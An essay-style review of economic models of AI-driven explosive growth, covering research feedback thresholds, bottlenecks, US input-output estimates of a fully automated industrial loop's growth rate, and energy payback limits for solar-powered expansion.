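*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research in which progress in one speeds up the others. Better chips and software mean more AI workers. Some of these workers develop the next chips and software, while others produce ordinary goods, and the income from those goods pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

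A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the condition works. Suppose that 1% more research effort eventually yields 5% better chips or 1% better software, and that AI does a share f of the work in every sector. Now add 1% more AI workers:

- Research effort on chips rises by f%, so chips improve by 5f%.
- Research effort on software also rises by f%, so software improves by f%.
- The output of ordinary goods rises by f% once investment in other equipment has caught up, and this pays for f% more chips.

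Altogether the economy can run 7f% more AI workers. If f is above one-seventh, or 14%, the original 1% produces a further increase of more than 1%, and growth keeps accelerating. Below that point, each round of feedback is smaller than the last but still adds to the total. At f = 7%, each round is half the size of the one before, so together they double the original effect.

The actual model has more links and uses estimates of how hard research has become in each field. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put the threshold at 13% if AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, and say that 8% would already double steady growth. The 13% is a share of the tasks that workers do now, so it doesn't conflict with Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines already do 81% of all tasks.

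According to the column, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to make growth explosive as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns have diminished much less in chip research than in other fields. In the simplified version, chips account for five of the seven parts of the feedback. This supports Karnofsky's intuition that some activities matter far more than others, but the result is about designing chips, which takes different skills and equipment from building and running fabs.

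The 13% threshold also assumes that σ is one, which rules out bottlenecks. When σ is below one, each additional AI worker becomes less valuable as their number grows, because the tasks they do are no longer what limits output. The first table above shows the same effect, with the machines' share of spending falling from 80% to 18% in ten years. As this happens, the feedback weakens and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can stay explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Crossing 13% once is therefore not enough, and the outcome depends on how fast automation spreads, as it does for Jones and Tonetti.

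The timing is also uncertain. Just above the threshold, an explosion could take many decades to become visible. In a simulation without bottlenecks, fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions an assumption behind such results, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful parts and combine the results. A factory loop that copies existing machines is less exposed to this problem, since a thousand robots can build a thousand identical solar farms without waiting for one another.

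Jones and Tonetti fix investment at a fifth of output, which fits poorly with an argument that depends on owners reinvesting far more. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, relaxed this assumption in its 2025 GATE model. GATE links the computing power used for AI to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to growth. Investors in the model choose how much to spend based on future returns, and expanding quickly costs them extra. The model can therefore represent a rush to build and part of its expense.

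### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil, one of GATE's developers, accepts that AI could speed up growth enormously but doubts that automating a narrow set of activities would be enough. He and Matthew Barnett have argued that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation, not from research. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* quotes Erdil as saying that the important feedback loops run through "broad automation and reinvestment of output into capital accumulation, chip production, productivity improvements".

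In the post, an engineer who builds AI systems replies that physical capital may be slow to build mainly because of the labor it requires. A medical MRI scanner often costs more than a million dollars. Much of that pays for skilled people and specialized equipment, whose costs are spread over few machines, and the equipment is expensive for the same reason. If skilled labor became nearly free, such machines could become much cheaper. The engineer got this breakdown from an AI model and did not trust its details, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. One reader was unconvinced that the remaining human work would be small. The reader noted that Google had reported that AI wrote 30% of its code, yet its programmers were only 10% faster because people still had to decide what to build and check the results.

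Erdil's view weakens the few-industries argument less than it first appears to. Making scanners, chips or power plants takes designers, machinists, electricians, drivers and purchasing staff, so automating a handful of industries means automating many occupations, though not every industry that employs people in those occupations. The argument fails only if "broad" automation has to include the production of what households buy.

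Benjamin Jones goes further in his review of Davidson's 2021 study, calling growth of 30% a year very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from about 0.3% to 3%, and might do so again. Jones replies that this ratio depends on a guess about ancient growth, and that a slightly different guess could make it a hundredfold or infinite. He says history does clearly show that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson concedes part of this, but responds that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out the 3% growth that followed.

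Jones also says that 25 years of such growth would make people about a thousand times richer. This would require new kinds of equipment as different from today's as airplanes are from horses, and the owners of the old equipment would try to stop the change. Davidson suggested that the early stages could happen without inventing new things to buy. Average world output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people already spend a million. Giving everyone that standard of living would be a hundredfold increase, enough for 18 years of growth at 30%. This addresses the worry about inventions better than the worry about bottlenecks, since part of what a million dollars buys is other people's time.

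Jones objects that automation alone may not let an economy produce more of what people want. A self-driving car needs no driver, but a second car doesn't get the passenger across town any faster, and if everyone has a second car, traffic gets worse. Replacing workers helps growth only where adding machines then increases output. He similarly argues that an AI that needs a larger particle collider to test its scientific theories will have to wait for someone to build it.

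### Bottlenecks for consumers and for machine builders

A steelworks without human employees could operate without nearly all the tasks that these authors expect to stay human. Jones and Tonetti mention helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sports, negotiating a delicate deal and rewiring a renovated building. The 2023 post cites courtroom lawyers, schoolteachers, artists and doormen at buildings with automatic doors to explain its ceilings.

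The loop could not do without electricians, and it might need someone to negotiate for ore. Benjamin Jones's list of things that improve slowly is more troubling because, alongside broken limbs and vacations, it includes generating electricity and extracting resources from mines, which are part of the loop. His example of travel is less of a problem for the loop. A commuter wants to arrive sooner, but a smelter mostly needs more tons of ore per day, and twice as many trucks can deliver that at the same speed if there are enough roads. None of these lists is a survey, so counting the items on each side wouldn't prove much, but they do mix what Sraffa called basic and non-basic products.

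The models do not separate the output of the automated industries from that of the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti divide a single kind of output between consumption, investment and research. Davidson and colleagues separate several kinds of research, but treat chips as bought with general output. GATE and Davidson's compute model also have only one kind of final output. In all of these models, a shortage of kindergarten teachers makes it harder to build a chip factory, only because teaching and factory construction are part of the same total.

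A small example shows how much this matters. Machines and people each have a weight of one half in production, σ is 0.5, and the number of people is fixed. The economy starts with one unit of machines. Investment initially adds 0.6 units per year and a tenth of the stock wears out each year, so the stock initially grows by 0.5 units per year. In the one-good version, new machines are a fixed share of general output. In the two-good version, machines make machines without people, at the same initial pace, and only consumer goods need human work.

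| Years | Machines (one good) | Machines (two goods) | Consumer goods (one good) | Consumer goods (two goods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 12 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 148 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 22,000 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the example with one good, the stock of machines levels off at 11 times its original size. Adding a second good lets the stock grow without limit, although land, ore and heat would limit it in reality. Yet after 20 years, consumers have only about a tenth more in the two-good economy than in the one-good economy. A model with a single good could therefore be nearly right about living standards but wrong about steel and computing power by a factor of thousands.

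Bayesian Investor writes in passing that dementia care and sports may resist automation, but that an industrial expansion doesn't need them, and expects the later limits to be things like energy. Charles Jones concludes that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Both can be correct if Jones means GDP and Bayesian Investor means industry. But Bayesian Investor also predicts 30% growth for the whole economy, which would require machines to produce much of what consumers buy or to become a very large part of GDP themselves.

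Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines do more than 85% of the tasks in making computers and electronics, compared with about half in retail, so the industries in the loop may have a head start. But machines have been taking over about 4% of the remaining tasks in electronics each year, and at that rate it would take more than 60 years to get from 15% human work to 1%. Their projections don't use these differences between industries, since each projection applies a single rate of improvement to the whole economy.

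A model that did combine them would give separate growth rates for machines and GDP. Suppose the stock and output of machines grow at 0.5 per year while everything else grows at 0.02. Real GDP growth is roughly the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. To reach 0.26, the threshold for explosive growth, machines would have to account for half of all spending.

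## What national accounts imply about the speed of growth

The machine growth rate in the last example, 0.5 per year, was an assumption. Whether real industries could grow that fast depends largely on how much equipment they need to make a dollar's worth of goods, which governments have tracked for decades. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses those figures to calculate a von Neumann growth rate for the United States, assuming that AI and robots can do all the work and that no other technology improves.

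### From purchase tables to a growth rate

When nobody consumes anything, a year's output has three uses. Industries use some of it up as materials, some replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest becomes new equipment. If everything grows at the same rate g, the new equipment comes to g times the existing stock. For an economy with a single good, this means

g = (1 − a)/k − d

Here a is the share of output that goes into materials, k is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose materials take half the output, each dollar of yearly output requires 70 cents of capital, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. Then the growth rate g is 0.61 per year, and the economy doubles in a little over a year.

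These inputs are invented, but Binder also gets a rate of 0.61 from the real US tables if labor is free and plants run as they do now. His calculation covers 398 industries, so a, k and d become matrices, and the growth rate comes from an eigenvalue, as it did for the economy of machines and power plants.

That rate is much higher than the normal 2% or 3% a year because the calculation assumes that robots are paid no wages, owners reinvest everything, and production has already shifted to the goods that expansion requires.

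The purchase tables are from 2017, which Binder says is the latest year available in this detail because they take years to compile. Separate accounts record about $27 trillion of equipment and structures in private industry. Binder adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities that private industry depends on. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value each year, and structures lose 2% to 4%.

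Many plants stand idle at night and on weekends, so longer hours would get more output from the same capital. In the one-good formula, a third more output lowers k to 0.525 and raises growth to 0.85. Binder's estimate for round-the-clock running, which allows for repairs and tool changes, is also 0.85. It is based on a Census Bureau survey of what plants could produce in a national emergency. If every plant ran every hour of the year, growth would be 1.38. Binder expects growth in an automated economy to be between 0.85 and 1.38.

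Robots and computers cost money, so the full model adds two industries to supply them. A $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers because it can work day and night, and each worker replaced also requires about $3,300 of data center capacity. Including these costs lowers the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79 per year. If robots and computers cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, still a doubling every 18 months.

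A tenfold increase is a mild test for the computing cost, though, because the $3,300 depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span four orders of magnitude. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder accepted that computing costs 1,000 times higher, or $3.3 million of hardware to replace each worker, could slow growth severely. He expected the problem to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

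To check whether the United States is unusual, Binder also repeated the free-labor calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look faulty. The other 16 average 0.54 per year, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States is also at 0.54, slightly below its 0.61 in the detailed tables, because the OECD data have only 45 broad industries.

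The main result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of American data. But Germany and France make things in much the same way, so a gap that large between them suggests that such estimates could easily be off by a quarter in either direction. Errors that affect the estimates for every country would also not show up in this comparison.

### Delays and consumption

A half-built factory ties up steel and concrete without producing anything, and the faster the economy grows, the more that costs. Suppose a dollar of working capital produces 79 cents of new capital a year after wear, but new capital takes τ years to start work. The capital that starts work today came from the smaller economy of τ years ago, so growth has to satisfy

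g = 0.79 × e^(−gτ)

Without a delay, the growth rate g is 0.79. A one-year delay lowers it to 0.49, and a two-year delay to 0.37. The second year lowers g by less than the first because a delay matters less when the economy is growing more slowly.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* treats buildings and other structures, which are about half of the capital, separately from equipment. If equipment starts work at once but materials for structures wait an average of six months before the structures start work, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.68. If the average wait is two years, growth falls to 0.49. The average wait is roughly half the construction time because materials arrive on site gradually.

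Binder's main estimate allows six months for structures and one month for equipment. The six months correspond to a construction project of about a year. Most factories now take one to two years, although Tesla built its factory in Shanghai in 168 days. The estimate therefore requires fairly quick construction, but builders have already worked that fast.

Consumption matters more. To estimate it, Binder uses the Ramsey model, a standard account of how a far-sighted planner would divide output between consumption now and growth later. The planner's preferred growth rate is

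(g − ρ)/η

where g is now the fastest possible rate, ρ measures how heavily the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder's results fit a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. With these values the planner reinvests a little more than half of what the economy could devote to growth.

The table adds the deductions one at a time. "Costlier mining and energy" assumes that mines need twice as much capital and that a more expensive power system replaces fossil fuels.

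| Growth rate per year | Plants run as now | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Also paying for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Also delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Also consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The threshold for explosive GDP growth is 0.26. Physical growth falls slightly short of the same threshold if plants run as they do now and people consume as the Ramsey model predicts. If plants run around the clock, it narrowly passes. Economists' estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. Other things being equal, an η of 1 would give 0.49 and an η of 2 would give about 0.25.

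The one-good formula gives a rough idea of how wrong the data could be before the result changed. If owners reinvested everything, growth would fall from 0.59 to 0.26 only if the loop needed nearly twice as much capital as Binder estimates. With the consumption in the table's last row, needing about a sixth more capital would be enough to lower growth to 0.26. The data are therefore good enough to show that machines could multiply very quickly if owners wanted them to, but the result is much less certain for an economy where people consume nearly half of what they could have invested.

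Competition between countries might raise saving. Binder imagines two equally large countries that could both grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the other's production after two years. In an arms race, that gap would be a strong motive to save, though it would matter less to countries that don't feel threatened.

A separate estimate gives a similar speed. Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively suggest that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year, given current physical technology and plenty of AI labor. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

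### The industries in the fastest-growing economy

The calculation also gives the size of each industry in the fastest-growing mix.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
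| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

Robots, data centers and all electronics together make up only about 8% of the fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery make up more than a third. Machines would therefore have to do many kinds of work besides supplying chips, power and robots, such as pouring foundations, casting and rolling steel, cutting gears and assembling trucks. Construction may be especially hard to automate, because each site is different and much of the work happens outdoors, on ground that nobody has prepared for robots.

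The industries that make durable equipment were already a small and distinct group in the United States in 1958. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, found that metalworking industries supplied 31% of the country's gross private investment that year, and that construction supplied most of the rest. The metalworking industries sold relatively few parts and materials to other industries for everyday use.

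The set is narrow relative to today's economy. The six existing industries in the table account for 62% of the fastest-growing economy but 10% of current US output. Most of what Americans spend their money on, including housing, health care, restaurants and schools, hardly appears in the loop. The shares are calculated in 2017 prices, which would change a great deal, so the rough proportions are more reliable than the exact figures.

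An industry's share measures how much of the loop's resources go into it when its supply can expand normally. An industry with a small share can still be essential to the loop, as the example of the special transformers showed.

Some services also stay in the loop, because factories pay lawyers and accountants and rent offices, and the tables count these as inputs to what the factories make. Even the model's data centers buy advertising, because real data-processing companies do. Automating the loop as the tables record it would therefore mean automating office work as well as factory work, though a loop designed for machines could drop some of the office work.

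### Getting there from today's economy

All these growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. A real economy would start with very few robots and many shops, offices and houses.

The simplest way to model the start is to imagine investors paying for a new automated loop out of the existing economy. Call the loop's capital K and suppose that the existing economy's yearly output, Y, stays constant. Each year the loop adds gK by reinvesting its own output, and investors add a share s of Y:

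dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, the loop's capital after t years is

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If the loop needs v dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, it produces as much as the existing economy when K equals vY. Total output has then doubled. Solving for the time gives

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s)

The whole US economy, including homes and public works, has roughly three dollars of capital per dollar of yearly GDP, so this example uses a v of 3, along with a g of 0.6. Americans spend about 13% of GDP on equipment, buildings and other physical capital. If all of that went into the loop, s would be 0.13, gv/s would be 13.8, and total output would double in 4.5 years.

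However, the formula allows a smaller v. A loop that grows at 0.6 per year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 60 cents a year per dollar of capital, so its v is at most about 1.7. Using the whole economy's v therefore overstates the wait for such a loop.

| Share of GDP invested in the loop | Years to double total output, v = 3 | Years to double total output, v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 3.4 |
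| 1% | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 11.3 |

Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth of its original size adds only about eight years, because reinvested output from the loop soon accounts for nearly all its growth. The loop's own growth rate, g, matters more: with v at 3 and 13% of GDP invested, halving g to 0.3 lengthens the wait from 4.5 years to 6.9. A government or company with modest funds could therefore start an industrial explosion if it could build a truly closed loop, though it would have to wait longer.

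The 13% case is less realistic than it looks. That figure includes money now spent replacing old equipment and buildings, so if all of it went into the loop, the rest of the economy's equipment and buildings would wear out without being replaced. The formula also treats all investment as interchangeable, but a country that builds mostly houses and offices cannot quickly switch to making machine tools.

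Binder's more detailed model deals with the second problem. It divides the US economy into 71 industries, none of which can produce more than its existing capital allows. Each year, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. The planner aims to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as quickly as possible without letting households' consumption fall below its present level.

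Machinery and metals double within months because they start out very small compared with what the loop needs. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already large and need a great deal of capital to expand. Binder therefore uses the growth of utilities to judge the progress of the whole economy. These are his results for plants running round the clock:

| Highest share of output saved | Average delay before new capital works | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling takes another |
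|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

With realistic saving and delays, the power supply takes about four to five years to double. The second doubling is much faster because by then the economy has built the heavy industry it lacked. Saving more than about 70% of output hardly speeds up growth, since the industries that make machinery can't absorb the extra money any faster.

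Tearing down unneeded buildings for parts doesn't help much either. Most of the roughly $50 trillion in fixed assets that the model starts with is in things like housing, shops, offices and hospitals. People still use most of these, and a demolished house supplies little that a steelworks can use. Even if builders could recover an implausibly large share of the materials, the power supply would double only a few months sooner.

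The early years could be uncomfortable for consumers. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive before they become cheap. One reader of his first study feared that interest rates would also rise sharply, which would hurt people who had lost their jobs to automation and had debts to refinance. The planner in the model avoids this by protecting everyone's consumption, but real markets might not.

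During the transition, physical output and GDP could also grow at very different rates. In a version with no delays and no growth in consumption, investment approaches 90% of output by the fourth year. If consumption stays at about four-fifths of the economy's original output but falls to a tenth of current output, then output has grown about eightfold at the original prices, while households consume the same amount as before. Statisticians would update those prices as machinery became cheaper, so official GDP could grow much less than eightfold.

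These timelines are probably optimistic, because the model's planner foresees everything and never builds the wrong factory, and because the model assumes that mature automation is available from the first day. They could also be too long, because companies may already have built many of the robots and factories that the model starts without by the time machines can do all this work. Binder does not estimate the net effect of these errors.

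### Production methods suited to cheap labor

The estimates so far assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, which companies chose when workers were expensive and capital was cheap. Binder's third study estimates how fast the loop could grow with methods better suited to robots, using only technology that exists or once existed. It also assumes that governments no longer delay construction with permits and that builders match the fastest projects on record. Under these assumptions, growth is 0.68 per year before any change in methods.

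The simplest change is to remove whatever these industries need only because people work in them, such as offices, payroll departments, lunches and drivers' cabs. This raises growth to 0.88, and Binder trusts this change most. Running average plants more like the best ones adds a modest amount.

Lighter, less durable equipment could raise growth further. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows about a billionfold over the 30-year life of a machine, so for nearly all of that time the machine is too small a part of the economy to matter. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be better. Industries could also use more robots and less specialized machinery, since Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace. All these changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 per year.

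Binder applied his free-labor calculation to US tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate had more than halved since then. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised both output per worker and the capital needed per unit of output. A 1947 steel mill that employs 50 people could suit a robot economy better than a modern mill that employs five, if the older mill needs less equipment per ton of steel.

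He therefore let the model make each of 97 kinds of goods by the cheapest of the methods used in five different years between 1947 and 2017. Growth reaches 1.12 per year with only the most comparable goods and no human overhead, and 1.84 with the most generous combination of assumptions. His overall estimate is between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

These figures are less reliable than the original ones. Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated how much cheaper designers could make each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those estimates. Matching goods across 70 years is also difficult, even for a simple good like steel. The 0.88 figure is more reliable because calculating it mostly involves leaving things out.

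Energy could slow this growth. In a later part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the maximum growth rate falls from 1.15 to 0.48 per year if solar panels replace fossil fuels and today's power plants.

### What the tables leave out

Binder's work is good evidence that the loop can make more than it wears out, but much weaker evidence that a group of industries can make all its own inputs, because the calculation largely assumes this. It treats the United States as a closed economy. If American factories now import a special lens or a refined metal, the model in effect assumes that they could get it from the American industry in the same category, at that category's average cost.

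The 398 categories are still broad. Machine tool manufacturing, for example, is a single category. If one crucial tool came from a single supplier that needed years to expand, the tables would not show it, because that supplier's sales are included in a much larger total.

Readers raised this problem with chips. One suspected that doubling the most advanced chipmaking every year would be the main constraint on the whole process. djbinder answered that the calculation describes an economy already arranged to grow quickly, in which chips are a small part of the capital. He added that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He acknowledged that a shortage within a broader industry might not show up in the tables, and that he had not looked into this in detail.

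The reader replied that everything depends on whether extra money can quickly expand an industry as complicated as chipmaking, and that chips might become the constraint at the fourth doubling instead of the first. The reader's argument is stronger, because chips' small share of capital shows only that they would be affordable if chipmakers could expand, and the disagreement is about whether they could.

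The capital data are also less detailed than the purchase data. The purchase data cover 398 industries, but the figures for capital per dollar of output cover only about 70, so each detailed industry takes the figure for its broader group. The model therefore gives a chip factory as much capital per dollar of output as a factory that assembles electronic instruments, although chipmaking needs far more. Correcting this might not change the overall growth rate much, since electronics make up a small part of the loop, but chips would account for a larger share of the capital the loop needs.

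Capital here means equipment and structures, not land, patents, software or workers' know-how. Binder assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is complete and that these workers are as competent as the people they replace. If it takes years to learn to run new plants well, the loop would grow more slowly even with every machine in place. His third study includes start-up time for heavy industrial plants, but it does not model a shortage of know-how.

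Some of the simplifications make growth look too slow, because official depreciation rates include obsolescence, which would not occur if technology stood still, and because large-scale production usually lowers costs. Others make growth look too fast. For example, machines that run longer may wear out sooner, which would lower the round-the-clock growth rate by about 2.5 percentage points and the every-hour rate by about nine. These corrections are small compared with the effects of saving, delays, and a missing input.

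A fully automated economy could grow well below its maximum rate, even in physical output. If the maximum were 0.59 per year and owners reinvested only a fifth of what they could, the economy would grow at about 0.12 per year. It could grow more slowly still if it depended on one slow supplier. Binder therefore goes too far in arguing that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen.

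Grilo (2026), reposting the Forethought interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is fair, since the tables don't show when robots will be able to work on building sites or whether people will allow it.

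## Energy and raw materials: physical estimates

National accounts record inputs in dollars, so a coming shortage of something that is still cheap can be hard to see in them. Physical estimates of energy and ore are a more direct check, because engineers know roughly how much energy it takes to make a kilogram of aluminum, and geologists know roughly how much copper is left.

### Energy payback as a speed limit

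Power plants take energy to build, and the energy payback time is how long a plant has to run to return that energy. A solar farm that produces one megawatt on average and took 8,760 megawatt-hours to build has a payback time of one year. If all the electricity from such farms goes into building more of them, capacity grows at a continuous rate of 100% per year and doubles in a little over eight months. Doubling takes less than a year because new panels start contributing as soon as they are up.

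In general,

g = f/T

where T is the payback time in years and f is the share of electricity that goes into building new power supply. Since f can't exceed one, no power source can multiply faster than 1/T, even if labor, land and factories cost nothing.

In practice f is well below one, because electricity also has to run everything that isn't helping to build power plants. If f is a third, the solar farm's growth falls to 0.33 per year and doubling takes about two years. Even with f at one, a six-month delay between spending energy on construction and getting the first power lowers growth from 1.0 to 0.70 per year.

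### Payback times today

The example is close to reality. The 2025 edition of *Photovoltaics Report*, from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE, gives a payback time for solar systems made in Europe of 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 years in the south. The July 2026 edition (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) gives about one year, depending on location, and a working life of about 20 years.

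These figures usually count primary energy, meaning the fuel a power station would have burned. In its historical comparison, Fraunhofer ISE assumes that the grid turns 35% of its fuel into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour from a panel counts as 2.9 kilowatt-hours of fuel saved. The International Energy Agency's solar program (IEA PVPS) also uses primary energy equivalents in its *Task 12 Life Cycle Assessment Fact Sheet* (2024).

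The payback time has to be calculated differently for an economy with no fuel-burning power stations. If the panel factory runs entirely on electricity, the payback time stays at one year, because the conversion applies to both the energy the factory uses and the energy the panels produce, and so cancels out. If the factory runs on heat from coal, and electricity has to replace that heat unit for unit, the payback time rises to 2.9 years. The real figure should be between these two.

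Binder uses US input-output tables to estimate payback times, meaning the time an industry needs to produce enough of its own product to replace its capital. For an economy that runs on electricity from large solar farms, with robots doing the work, he gets 1.6 years for electricity, 29 days for machine tools, 19 days for steel and 10 days for computing. Electricity's payback time is by far the longest. It alone limits growth to 0.64 per year, which largely explains why the maximum for the whole economy falls to 0.48.

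Today's mostly fossil-fueled power industry takes only about 30 days to generate the electricity used to build it, because building a gas plant uses little electricity and the energy in the gas was already in the ground. Binder's loop slows down when it switches to solar power because it loses that stored energy. In the fossil-fueled version, though, making all energy free raises maximum growth from 1.15 per year to only about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

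### Solar, nuclear and fossil economies

*The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a separate comparison based on the projected costs of each power source. It assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, which raises total electricity demand by 42%. These are the maximum growth rates before construction delays and consumption:

| Costs as of | Solar without storage | Solar with four-hour batteries | Wind | Nuclear |
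|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 2030 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2035 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

With today's mix of fossil fuels, the rate is 0.79, or 0.58 if oil and gas become five times as expensive to extract. Owners who wanted to move quickly would therefore have a strong reason to keep burning fossil fuels, regardless of the effect on the climate.

Batteries reduce solar's growth rate by about a third, but a solar-powered loop can't leave them out, because these rates assume that factories run around the clock. Four hours of storage won't keep a steelworks running through a winter night, so the 0.45 for solar with batteries is probably too high for an economy with no other power source. A mix of sources would need less storage.

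Adding the delays from the earlier economy-wide estimate lowers the growth rate from 0.45 to about 0.40 per year, and adding that estimate's consumption lowers it to about 0.20. At that rate the loop would double every three and a half years, which is very fast, but the rate is below the 0.26 per year that counts as explosive. For growth to be explosive with 2030 solar technology, owners would have to reinvest more than the economy-wide estimate assumes.

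### A power system built to multiply

Solar panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. According to Fraunhofer ISE, a standard panel weighs 11.6 kilograms per square meter, of which glass makes up about two-thirds and silicon less than 3%. An economy that doubles every few months would gain little from making panels last 20 years, so it could build them with less glass.

Binder therefore worked out how little energy a solar power system could take to build if each part had to last only one year. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square meter. A machine rolls it out and staples it to the ground. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. Aluminum cables on steel towers carry the power to factories.

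For a system with storage and 1,000 kilometers of transmission, the energy cost for each watt of average supply is:

| Part | Energy to build (megajoules per watt) |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and towers | 0.57 |
| Storage | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the energy payback time is 0.90/0.0864, or about 10 days. This is stricter than the usual calculation for solar panels, because most of the inputs are measured in primary energy and the output in electricity. Nearly two-thirds of the energy input is for collecting, converting and moving the power. If the factories stood next to the panels, the payback time would fall to about four days, and with 3,000 kilometers of transmission it would rise to 28.

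The factories that make all this also take energy to build. Normally this hardly matters, because that energy is spread over decades of output. But when everything doubles every two weeks, the average factory is less than three weeks old. The plant that makes the silicon power switches, for example, would need to run for 151 days before the energy passing through it matched the energy used to build it.

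To include this, let B measure how much energy the factories tie up. The payback time then becomes T + B × g, because faster growth leaves less time to spread the cost, and the growth rate has to satisfy

g × (T + B × g) = 1

With T at 10.4 days and B at 154 square days, g is 0.054 per day, and the system doubles in 13 days. Adding the time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the doubling time without those delays would be 32 days instead of 13.

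These are all limits on how fast the power supply could grow if nothing else held it back, not predictions that anything will double in two weeks. Binder expects that robots, vehicles and chips could be slower to multiply, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze from physics.

### What exists and what Binder assumes

| Part of the system | What exists | What the design assumes |
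|---|---|---|
| Panels | Glass and silicon panels with a life of about 20 years | Plastic film with two perovskite layers, 25% efficient, lasting a year outdoors |
| Storage | Batteries that use far more material for the energy they store | Iron-air cells with a catalyst that lasts a year |
| Transmission | Overhead aluminum lines | The same lines, built much faster |
| Factories | Plants built to last for decades | 36 kinds of lighter plant, most of them built in two to three weeks |
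| Labor | Construction crews | As many robots as the work requires |

Perovskites are crystals that absorb light in very thin layers, and a tandem cell stacks two layers that capture different colors. All-perovskite tandems have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, so the assumed 25% is ambitious for a mass-produced panel but not absurd. Durability is less certain. Laboratories have run the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours. However, Binder estimates that switching to a simpler catalyst would lower the storage system's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%.

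The factories are the weakest part of the estimate, because Claude estimated the plants' sizes and how long they would take to build. It allowed five weeks for an aluminum smelter, which nobody has achieved. Binder's comparison with industry data is somewhat reassuring because most of the plants tie up between a sixth as much energy as their closest existing counterparts and about the same amount, though trucking ties up only one-nineteenth as much.

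Assuming "as many robots as the work requires" can also mean assuming a large number of robots. Binder allows 24 hours of robot work for each ton of transmission tower. If the system already supplied 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), about as much as the world's present energy use, doubling it in 16 days would take some 16 million robots for the towers alone.

The argument for explosive growth doesn't depend on anything this extreme. With an energy payback time of 1.6 years, growth of 0.26 per year would take about two-fifths of all electricity. If better panels and lighter equipment cut the payback time to six months, it would take about an eighth. Fairly ordinary progress might achieve that. Fraunhofer ISE finds that the payback time of silicon rooftop systems has fallen by 12.8% with each doubling of cumulative production. Six more doublings at that rate would lower it by more than half.

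### How fast solar power is growing now

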